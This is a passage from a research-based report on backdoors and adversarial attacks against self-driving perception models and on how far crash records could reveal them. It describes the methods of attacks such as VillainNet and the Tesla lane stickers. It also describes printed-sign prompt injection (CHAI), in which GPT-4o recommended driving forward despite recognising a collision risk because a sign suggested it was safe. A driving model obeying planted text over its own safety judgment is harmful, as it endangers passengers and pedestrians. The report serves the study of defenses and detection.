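A defender can also look for triggers in the camera images without altering the model. STRIP blends each new image with several clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary stop sign should change when the image is blended with pictures of other signs. If a sticker on the sign triggers the backdoor, the prediction stays "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows.

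STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a model is unsure and low when it is confident. For *N* blended images, the average is

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

where *p*ₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class *i* for blended image *n*. If the model divides its probability equally between four signs, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives 99% to "speed limit" and 1% to one other sign, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and STRIP treats the image as suspicious.

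A trigger that works only on stop signs may escape this check, because blending the stop sign with another picture can disable it. The check also takes computing power, since with ten blended images per frame and 30 frames a second, the car would have to run the model 300 extra times every second.

The car then needs a safe way to respond. A website can reject a suspicious image, but a car approaching a junction still has to decide whether to stop. It could fall back on a map or slow down, but if it slows down, an attacker might use the trigger just to make cars brake.

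### Pruning and retraining

Removing a backdoor would let a developer keep an expensive model. In fine-pruning, the developer deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images, because neurons that detect a trigger are often inactive on those images. The developer then trains the remaining network on clean data to recover its accuracy. This works poorly if the neurons that detect the trigger also help with ordinary driving.

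In another method, SEAM, the developer first retrains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The developer then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled images to restore the normal task. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need images without it.

TrojAI scored removal methods with a measure called *fidelity*:

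fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀

where *S* is the attack success rate, *A* is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after treatment. If a method cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 98% to 93.1%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a model that never had a backdoor, only the accuracy part counts.

The table compares weight pruning with two methods that use 300 clean reference images. Both compare the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the reference images. One rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activity so the network can still give an answer.

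| Method | Attack success after treatment | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, but 0.94 fits the other columns better. Pruning seriously damaged clean models, so using it as a precaution could ruin a model that has no backdoor.

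Correcting the internal activity worked much better, but the method had been trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. It also needed suitable reference images. In a separate experiment, using images from a different kind of scene raised the attack success rate after treatment from 18% to 29%.

Even with a success rate of 7%, an attacker could succeed by targeting many signs. If the results on different signs are independent, putting stickers on 20 signs would give a 77% chance of fooling the model at least once. Because of this remaining risk, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved.

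### Why lane detectors need different methods

Neural Cleanse tries each class as the attacker's target, and STRIP checks whether the predicted class changes. A lane detector returns points instead of a class, and an attacker could try to shift them by any amount in either direction. Han and colleagues therefore ruled out both methods as defenses against their two-cone attack.

A defender could instead look for a small patch that shifts the predicted lane as far as possible. But adversarial patches can also do this to a detector with no backdoor, and without a set of classes to compare, it is hard to decide how small a patch or how large a shift is suspicious. Blending road scenes as STRIP does would also create images with two sets of lane markings, so the correct output would be unclear. These defenses are easier to adapt to object detectors because they still give each box a class.

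Han and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which doesn't need classes. When they deleted a few neurons, the cones still triggered the backdoor. When they deleted more, the detector became much worse on images both with and without cones. They also tried a filter designed to undo the image-shrinking trick that hides the cones from labellers, but the cones were still visible in the filtered image. They suggested randomly cropping images before shrinking them, or comparing each image with its shrunken version, but did not test either.

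One TrojAI method might be easier to adapt to models that choose a path or a steering command. It measures how much each part of the input affects an agent's choice of action and its estimate of how well it is doing. In a simple game where agents had to avoid lava, clean agents reacted strongly to lava in front of them, but the backdoored agent in one example did not. A detector based on these measurements had an AUC of at least 0.98 in two versions of the game. However, driving is far more complicated, and the researchers trained the detector on agents whose backdoors they already knew about.

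### Natural trojans

A model can develop a trigger-like weakness without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows show them in fields. They call such weaknesses *natural trojans*, and an attacker who discovers one may be able to exploit it like a planted backdoor.

Natural trojans make it harder to interpret a reconstructed trigger. Suppose a developer finds that a small yellow patch turns stop signs into speed limit signs. Someone may have poisoned the data, or a road crew may have put yellow maintenance stickers on most of the speed limit signs in the area where the company recorded its training data. The recordings and the trained weights could be identical in both cases. The developer would need evidence of who put up the stickers and why, and records of where the data came from might not provide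 it.

Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, tries to identify natural triggers by comparing a patch with the normal differences between two classes. It looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activity, when swapped between stop signs and speed limit signs, also swaps their labels. If the patch changes mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. For example, a patch that looks like the number 50 probably works because real speed limit signs have numbers on them. Adding Ex-Ray to one existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

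False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though NIST had trained the models to resist adversarial examples and make few ordinary mistakes so that detectors would not confuse these weaknesses with backdoors. A driving model without this training could cause more false alarms.

For a carmaker, a natural trojan may be as urgent to fix as a planted one. The main difference is that a planted trojan gives the company more to investigate, because whoever planted it may still have access to the company's data or servers and may have planted others.

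### A backdoor that works only in some configurations

Some models, called *SuperNets*, adapt to changing conditions by using only part of their network at a time. A SuperNet can contain as many as 10¹⁹ of these subnetworks, which share weights. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that uses a slow but accurate subnetwork to read signs in a storm and a faster, less accurate one in sunshine. The paper's attack plants a backdoor that works only in the subnetworks the attacker chooses. If the attacker chose the storm subnetwork, tests in good weather would miss the backdoor even if the trigger was present.

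Restricting the backdoor in this way is difficult because the subnetworks share weights. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a SuperNet with the usual method, the trigger worked almost 100% of the time in nearly every subnetwork they sampled. When they poisoned only the target subnetwork, the trigger still worked more than half the time in many others.

VillainNet measures how different each subnetwork is from the target, for example by comparing their computation needs or counting the weights they share. It uses this measure during training to keep the backdoor from spreading to other subnetworks. In one test on traffic signs, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in the target subnetwork and about as often as random guessing in the other subnetworks sampled. The attacker has to know the SuperNet's design and the rules the car uses to choose a subnetwork.

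A defender had to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If the defender picks subnetworks at random, an average of 66 means that about 1.5% of them reveal the backdoor, so testing 300 would leave about a 1% chance of missing it. This takes a lot of computation, but 300 is far fewer than 10¹⁹ subnetworks. A carmaker that knows its cars use only ten subnetworks could test just those.

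Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), describes a much greater danger, in which attackers could take control of a self-driving taxi, hold its passengers hostage and threaten to crash it. It also says the flaw can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, and compares finding the backdoor to finding one needle among 10 quintillion straws.

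The paper's experiments do not support these claims. Oygenblik and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, which contains pictures of German traffic signs. The attack made the classifier give the wrong label about 99% of the time. A wrong label does not let anyone steer a car remotely, and the attack applies only to SuperNets. The figure of 66 also contradicts the comparison with a single needle.

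### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

VillainNet makes detection more expensive, but under certain conditions an attacker can make it practically impossible. In their 2022 work, Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They prove different results depending on what the tester can see:

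- **The tester can only choose inputs and observe the answers.** An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor whatever method the developer uses to train the model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- **The tester can also examine all the weights and the training data.** An attacker can still plant an undetectable backdoor in two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding hidden patterns in random data are too hard to solve efficiently.

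The first result uses the backdoor based on digital signatures. Someone who sees examples of triggered inputs still can't create new ones without the secret key. However, the backdoor's design doesn't hide the part of the network that checks the signature, so a tester who examined the weights might find it.

In one of the networks covered by the second result, the answer depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

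Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

The developer normally draws the numbers *g*ᵢ at random and then trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker instead chooses values of *g*ᵢ that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding a matching key to the input *x* shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and can use unaltered data and the correct training program. A developer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and checking that the training used them.

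The second result does not cover deep networks like those in cars, because their developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this type of backdoor could survive such training. This type also has a weakness that the signature backdoor avoids. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the key can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input.

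Neither result covers physical triggers such as stickers, because both rely on small, precisely calculated changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the signature backdoor that tolerates some noise, but they did not test it on a physical system.

Backdoors planted through poisoned labels can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a defender who can examine the model and has as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The defender can repeat the attacker's training process and learn the same rule for recognising triggers, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to teach the model. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not reconstruct.

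This result would help a carmaker only after it had collected examples of the trigger, and it might have none before an attack. After several crashes at signs with yellow stickers, investigators could photograph the signs and start to work out which colours and shapes activate the backdoor. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly or design the poisoned images around a secret.

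### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. One method that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger is a change much smaller than the noise, the average is almost the same with and without the trigger, however the attacker built the model.

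The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answers do not change too abruptly between similar inputs. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. A bright sticker on a road sign changes a whole patch of the image, so enough noise to hide the sticker would probably also make the sign hard to read.

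Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. Their methods do not require access to the model's weights, but depend on a known pattern in the correct answers.

For example, suppose the correct outputs follow a linear rule, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), for any *r*. If *x* might contain a trigger, the developer picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input looks random by itself, so the model has no trigger to respond to. Protecting a sign classifier this way would require a similar rule connecting the correct labels of different road images, and no such rule is known.

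## What has been found in real vehicles and deployed models

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in the driving model of a car on the road. Researchers have used stickers to steer a production Tesla into the oncoming lane, but nobody had tampered with that car's model.

### Four levels of evidence

Fernández Llorca and colleagues rank research on attacks against vehicle AI by how close it comes to real traffic. At level I, someone has shown a weakness in a type of algorithm that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as detecting faces. At level II, the task is part of driving, such as classifying traffic signs. Level III adds an experiment in a vehicle or a similar testbed. Level IV is a reported vulnerability affecting a self-driving car on the road.

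A 2024 review reported no known poisoning incident, in the media or in earlier research. It placed most of the backdoor studies it covered at level II, including triggers for sign classifiers and LiDAR detectors, and one that made a traffic-control system cause a jam. Only one backdoor study reached level III. It made the lane detector of a small test vehicle give the wrong output, a description that fits Han and colleagues' two-cone attack.

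By the same definitions, some other backdoors also reach level III, including the mud trigger that sent an indoor robot out of its lane. But level III covers both a robot moving at walking pace and a production car running the manufacturer's own software, and a test on the production car is much better evidence about the cars people drive. In the backdoor experiments at this level, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

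Even an incident at level IV is not necessarily an attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues place a Tesla's crash with a truck at that level and two incidents involving camera systems between levels III and IV, but they consider all three probably benign, meaning that nobody caused them on purpose. They add that weaknesses in conventional software seem to be more common in practice than attacks on AI.

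No case appears to have been publicly reported since then, as of December 2026. Recent news stories about hijacked self-driving cars describe laboratory work. For example, El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) is about VillainNet, the attack on image classifiers. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance isn't such a case, because it involved a language model and no hidden trigger.

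### Public model repositories

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detection methods were tested on models from public repositories, where developers share trained models, and that the tests found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. This result does not rule out backdoors, and the detectors could have missed some because they often did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of model.

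Detectors could also miss a backdoor that works only part of the time. In one round of TrojAI, NIST included a backdoored language model only if its triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors all had perfect scores. Reese and colleagues tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In another round, with models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers made little difference to most detectors.

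Some files in model repositories run malicious code when someone loads them, whether or not the weights contain a backdoor. An intruder who used such a file to take control of an engineer's computer might be able to reach a carmaker's training data.

PoisonGPT, the tampered language model, relied on *typosquatting*, in which an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a trusted name and waits for people to confuse the two. It was a demonstration, and Reese and colleagues say that most publicly known cases of model poisoning are either academic demonstrations like this one or fairly simple attempts.

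They also caution that the absence of hidden triggers in deployed systems does not guarantee safety. They expect attackers to have more reason to develop backdoors as more infrastructure and consumer products depend on AI.

### Stickers that steered a Tesla

The best-known attack on a production car's driving model used small white stickers on the road. *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues at Tencent's Keen Security Lab and two universities, describes the attack on a Tesla Model S running Autopilot software from 2018.

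The researchers first reverse-engineered the software to find where the car's computer stored the camera image and the resulting *lane image*, in which brighter pixels mean greater confidence that there is a lane line. They could then draw a marking on the camera image and see whether the car detected a lane, without needing to know how the lane detector worked internally.

The aim was a marking that the car would notice and the driver would not. Jing and colleagues gave each candidate a score:

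score = total brightness of the fake lane in the lane image / total brightness added to the camera image

Software searched for the marking length, width, position and brightness that gave the highest score. On five camera images, the highest-scoring markings were on average 2 cm wide, 93 cm long and about 12.6 metres ahead of the camera. One was 1 cm wide and only 12 steps brighter than the road on a scale of 0 to 255. Markings had to be brighter on dirty ground, probably because a faint line stands out less there.

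The researchers then put real stickers on the ground. A single strip 1 cm wide and 1.5 metres long produced a fake lane while the car was between 15 and 3 metres away, in both bright and dark conditions. Turning the strip by 15 or 30 degrees made the fake lane fainter.

The steering test took place at a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop. With Autopilot steering at about 40 km/h and nobody touching the controls, the car followed the stickers, moved 5.1 metres off course and continued in the oncoming lane.

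Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have intervened in time, because the swerve took 0.918 seconds and people need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. The whole swerve must have taken longer, because a car that starts out driving straight would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 m/s² to move 5.1 metres in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. The driver would therefore have had more time to react, although a car only has to move a metre or two sideways before it is in the path of oncoming traffic.

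Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour while Autopilot was steering, and emphasised that drivers must pay full attention. In its reply, Tesla did not mention a plan to fix the weakness. It has since replaced much of its driving software, partly by switching to an end-to-end model in 2024, so the result does not show that the same stickers would fool a current Tesla.

The lane detector failed because it was too sensitive and classified a faint strip as a lane line. It had not learned to respond to any trigger.

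Jing and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on Tesla's cameras, which Nassi and colleagues published in 2020. It used a projector to display *phantoms*, images that the car treated as real objects. An attacker can switch off the projector and leave nothing behind, but the projections worked only in the dark and a driver could easily notice them. Production cars are not always this easy to fool, since only 2 of the 30 combinations in the commercial traffic-sign study hid a sign.

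### Patches that wait for a sound or a laser

An attack can stay dormant until triggered even if the model has no backdoor. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed printed patches that fool an object detector only while someone plays a particular sound at the camera.

The sound is too high for people to hear, and it acts on the camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser uses a motion sensor to detect shaking and compensates for it. Certain tones make the sensor vibrate, and it then reports movement that isn't there. If the sensor takes *f*ₛ readings a second and the tone has frequency *f*, the false movement has frequency

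|*f* − *n* *f*ₛ|

where *n* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. With 1,000 readings a second, for example, a tone at 20,030 Hz looks like shaking at 30 cycles a second. The stabiliser tries to correct for this and blurs the picture.

Zhu and colleagues then searched for a pattern that would work only with that blur. In simplified form, they minimised

*L*(blurred patch, attacker's answer) + λ *L*(patch without that blur, correct answer)

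where *L* is the penalty for giving a different answer and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The full version has two more terms, which make the pattern easier to print and disguise it as an ordinary picture. The formula resembles the one for training on poisoned data, but here the model's weights stay fixed and the software changes the pattern on the patch.

For the outdoor tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a small research vehicle, less than 3 metres long, and drove it towards the patch at 5 km/h. Three public detectors then processed the video. When they had designed the patch for the detector being tested, it hid a real stop sign in 100% of frames and created a fake one in 86%. On other detectors, the figures were 98% and 64%. The blur alone, without a patch, hid the sign in about 3% of frames.

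These percentages come from the best 150 consecutive frames in each video of about 300, so they overstate how well the attack worked over the whole approach. Sound also weakens quickly with distance. A loudspeaker array 30 cm wide worked well from 5 metres away, but at 7 metres the success rate was 70% for hiding a sign and 48% for creating one, even in the best 50 frames. A tiny loudspeaker on the victim's car needed much less power, but someone would have to attach it. The attack also needs a camera with a stabiliser that responds to sound, and the researchers tested phones rather than car cameras.

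In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues used a laser instead of sound as the trigger. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a laser that flashes in time with the rows leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. The patch fools the detector only when the stripe is there. This may be closer to a threat to real cars, since *L-HAWK* reports that cameras used by Tesla and by Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, also record row by row.

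One study tested a dashcam in a moving car and compared three goals. The table shows the average success rate for each goal over the best 50 consecutive frames (less than two seconds of video), with the car moving at 5 km/h.

| Goal | Detector the patch was designed for | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a stop sign | 100% | 90% |
| Create a fake stop sign | 83% | 27% |
| Change an object's label | 69% | 38% |

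The paper's main result is a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, which is close to the average for hiding and creating signs when the attacker knows the detector. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car. The car was never more than 15 metres from the patch during the test, and in a separate stationary test the patch had almost no effect beyond 12 metres, a shorter distance than a car needs to stop at 50 km/h.

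In the stationary tests, the reported average success rate for creating a fake sign was 88.4%, but that includes tests with the laser off, which counted as successes when the patch did nothing. With the laser on, the average was 79%.

The attack succeeded less often at higher speeds, partly because it was harder to keep the laser on the camera. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the share of frames in which the attack hid a stop sign fell from 100% to 84%, and the share in which it produced a fake one fell from 85% to 52%. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a small robot with its own detection software, programmed to stop at stop signs, and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They did not test it on a production car's driving system. They informed the vendors concerned.

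Both patches show that a car without a backdoor can misread a sign once and read it correctly every other time. They could also mislead an investigator. Three programs for finding adversarial patches flagged at least 99% of the laser patches when the stripe was present, but less than 5% when it was absent. A clean copy of the model would also read the sign correctly, unless the investigator knew to recreate the stripe.

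### Printed signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can try giving them written instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, printed signs with messages such as "Proceed" and placed them where a vehicle's camera would see them. The attacker must be able to send the model test images and must know the standing instructions its developer gives it, but does not need access to its weights or training data.

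The wording mattered most, but colour also had an effect. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* (Ismail, 2026) describes a model that had correctly decided to stop for pedestrians on a crossing. The word "Proceed" in black on neon green did not change that decision, but the same word in yellow on a darker green did. Burbano and colleagues therefore used software to search for the best combination of words and colours across many pictures, so that the sign would also work in scenes it had not been designed for.

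Researchers tested a backdoor attack on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. They also used a small robotic vehicle in a scene where another one blocked its path, so the right answer was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer with and without a sign.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
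|---|---|---|---|
| New road scenes in DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| New road scenes in DriveLM | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the attack caused only some of its failures. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to its better ability to read text. In one test, GPT-4o recognised that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended doing so because the sign suggested it was safe.

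The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. An attacker could make a sign less obvious by writing it in a language that few people nearby can read.

The sign beside the route worked on GPT-4o about as often as real red balloons worked on Ni and colleagues' backdoored model, and it didn't require tampering with the model. The advantage of the backdoor is that its trigger, a balloon, looks harmless.

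Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models and a miniature vehicle, not a production car. Ismail writes that the attack does not necessarily endanger existing self-driving cars yet. In a Waymo robotaxi, a misleading sign would also have to get past the layer that checks each proposed path.

### Remote access to Chinese-made buses

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and another from the Dutch company VDL inside a mine to block outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, the manufacturer could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

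Yutong said it complies with local laws and uses vehicle data for maintenance and improvements. Ruter found a capability but did not report that anyone had misused it.

This is access through conventional software, although some people would call it a backdoor. Stopping the bus would take a command over the mobile network and would not involve a learned model or a trigger on the road. Many manufacturers use similar connections to update their vehicles. The US connected-vehicle rule addresses this kind of access.

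Remote access could be used to add a backdoor if a vehicle had a learned driving model and the manufacturer could replace its weights in an update. The Norwegian tests found nothing of that kind. An operator can limit remote access by controlling the vehicle's network connection, but this would not disable a backdoor already in the weights.

### Unexplained braking and crashes

Cars with driver assistance sometimes brake hard when there is nothing in the way. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Drivers said the braking happened without warning, apparently at random, and often several times in one journey. The complaints do not establish a cause, and nothing in them suggests tampering.

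In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to a test version of FSD led to false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer. The cause was an ordinary software error, but drivers would have seen a car that had behaved normally suddenly brake for no visible reason, as they might with a backdoor.

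Investigators may need the manufacturer's help to find such a cause. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the relevant data can be spread across several devices in the car, and that reading it may take special software. Manufacturers keep the designs of their systems private, and many collision investigators have no training in automated driving. Drivers may also misunderstand what the system can do, or blame the car for their own mistakes. Many crashes have happened after drivers fell asleep or deliberately let the car do more than its level of automation allowed.

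A crash investigation aims to establish a probable cause, which requires less certainty than a criminal conviction. Investigators would still need more than the lack of another explanation to attribute unexplained braking to a backdoor. They could look for an object or condition that repeatedly makes the car's model brake but has no effect on a clean copy. This could still be a natural trojan, meaning one that arose in ordinary training, so they would also need evidence that someone had planted it.

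## What the absence of documented cases shows

Researchers have planted working backdoors in driving models, so such backdoors are possible even if no incident is ever documented. These experiments provide almost no evidence about how often backdoors occur in cars on public roads, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The lack of any documented case provides some evidence that they are rare, but how much depends on whether someone would probably have discovered a backdoor in a real car by now.

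### Three explanations for a clean record

The simplest explanation is that nobody has planted a backdoor in a model that reached the road. Another is that someone has, but the trigger has never appeared in front of an affected car, perhaps because the attacker is saving it. A trigger may also have already made a car do something dangerous without anyone recognising the cause. The police might have blamed the driver, or engineers might have treated the failure as an ordinary error and retrained the model. A company could also have found a backdoor and removed it without telling anyone.

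The public record would look the same whether no driving model has a backdoor, a backdoor is dormant, or someone has used one without being detected. Better crash investigations could reveal a backdoor that someone has used, but not one that is still dormant. To find a dormant backdoor, someone would have to inspect the model or its training data.

### How far a clean record should change the estimate

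The philosopher Elliott Sober judges whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence by comparing how likely the observation would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone drags a net through a lake and catches no small fish. If the net has large holes, this result is equally likely whether or not the lake contains small fish, so it is no evidence either way. With a fine net, the same result would be good evidence that there are none.

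Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that at least one driving model on public roads contains a planted backdoor. Let *q* be the probability that there would still be no documented case if one did. Without a backdoor there is nothing to document, so a clean record is certain, leaving aside false reports. Then

chance of a backdoor, given a clean record = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

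If the estimated probability of a backdoor is *p* = 5% before considering the absence of documented cases, and a backdoor would have an 80% chance of escaping notice (*q* = 0.8), that absence lowers the estimate only to 4.0%. If the chance of escaping notice is 10% (*q* = 0.1), the estimate falls to 0.5%.

The 5% is invented, and nobody has the data to calculate a real figure. With a starting estimate of 20%, the same two values of *q* give 16.7% and 2.4%. The result depends on *q*, so a clean record is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed a backdoor.

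A clean record can never make a backdoor more likely, because *q* can't be greater than 1. Even if a skilled attacker were certain to leave no trace, *q* would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 5%.

The value of *q* depends heavily on how often the attacker uses the backdoor. Suppose investigators have a 20% chance of recognising and publicising it each time. After one use, *q* is 0.8. After ten uses, if the chances are independent, it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the estimate falls from 5% to 0.6%. The chances may not be independent, because if the car never saves its camera images, the cause would stay hidden every time. But ten similar crashes would attract attention that a single crash would not. If nobody has triggered the backdoor, *q* is close to 1 unless someone inspects the model.

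New software also has a shorter record. Version 15 of Tesla's FSD reached US customers only in November 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to discover any backdoor in it.

### What a crash leaves behind

More than 99% of US vehicles have an event data recorder, which saves a short record of the car's motion in a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) describes the recorder's main purpose as helping investigators understand details such as speed, braking and throttle position just before the crash. The existing standard calls for two readings a second over the 5 seconds before the crash. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres between readings.

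In December 2024, NHTSA increased the required recording of pre-crash data from 5 seconds to 20, with ten readings a second, because research had found that 5 seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at junctions or before a car left the road. Manufacturers objected that the change would require more memory, and larger power reserves to save the data if the crash cut the electricity. In May 2026, NHTSA postponed the change, which now applies to a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031.

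Even the longer recording would not reveal a yellow sticker on a stop sign, because it would show that the car didn't brake but not what the camera captured or how the model classified the sign. US rules also don't require the recorder to save whether a driver-assistance system was steering.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 left large gaps in the data. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night, at more than 115 km/h. The drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and investigators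 never found out why the data was missing. The car had also stopped sending data to Ford five and a half minutes before the impact.

In the Philadelphia crash, the computer saved only the last 2 seconds of data before impact, along with one low-resolution camera image per second. The car was travelling at about 32 metres a second, so the images were taken about 32 metres apart. A trigger the size of a Post-it note would probably not have been visible in any of them. Without Ford's help, investigators also could not have read the data or established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

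Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with these cars. The NTSB found that one driver was looking at the car's touchscreen, and that the other was speeding, impaired and probably using a phone. It also concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not detect a stationary vehicle at that speed at night. However, a backdoor that hid a stationary car from the detector could have left much the same data, showing no braking by the driver or the system. An investigator who could already explain the crash by a distracted driver and a known technical limit would have little reason to look for a backdoor.

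According to the NTSB, the EU requires recorders in new cars to save the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB wants US recorders to save similar data for Level 2 systems, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider this. Such data would show whether automatic steering was on, but not why the car turned.

To test for a backdoor, an investigator would need to rerun the model on the original camera images, using a copy of the weights that were in the car at the time. The company may have kept the images and weights, but a device that records vehicle motion doesn't store them.

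### Which crashes reach a regulator

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 systems and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must file monthly reports of many minor collisions that makers of Level 2 systems do not have to report.

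The order covers only crashes. If the yellow sticker made a car drive through a stop sign without hitting anything, the manufacturer would not have to report it. An attacker could therefore test a trigger at a quiet junction without creating an official record.

Companies also only have to report the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when the NTSB contacted it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. 83% of Tesla's reports came from data the cars sent automatically. The NTSB concludes that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported. A crash caused by a backdoor would therefore be more likely to appear in the official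 data if it involved a Tesla than a car that doesn't send crash data to its manufacturer.

Outside researchers see less of the crash data than NHTSA does. A company can ask to keep three items confidential: the version of its automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also wants companies that can receive data from their cars to be required to identify and report crashes. A researcher looking for crashes that share a software version and an unusual roadside object would need information that companies can currently withhold.

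NHTSA can look for such links, and its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* lists finding common patterns as one reason for collecting the reports. A trigger that caused many crashes might produce a visible pattern, but a single crash would not. In the EU, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must report serious safety incidents to the authorities, who face the same difficulty recognising an isolated attack.

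Even if an investigator suspected a backdoor, few people could check for one, because most manufacturers keep their weights private. NHTSA has broad legal power to demand information, which might extend to weights, but its order covers crash reports, not models. An investigator who had the weights would still have to rule out a natural trojan, and some backdoors can in theory escape every efficient test.

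These gaps suggest a high *q* for a backdoor used once against a privately owned car. *q* should be lower for a trigger that repeatedly affected robotaxis, because their operators have to report minor collisions and can examine their own vehicles.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

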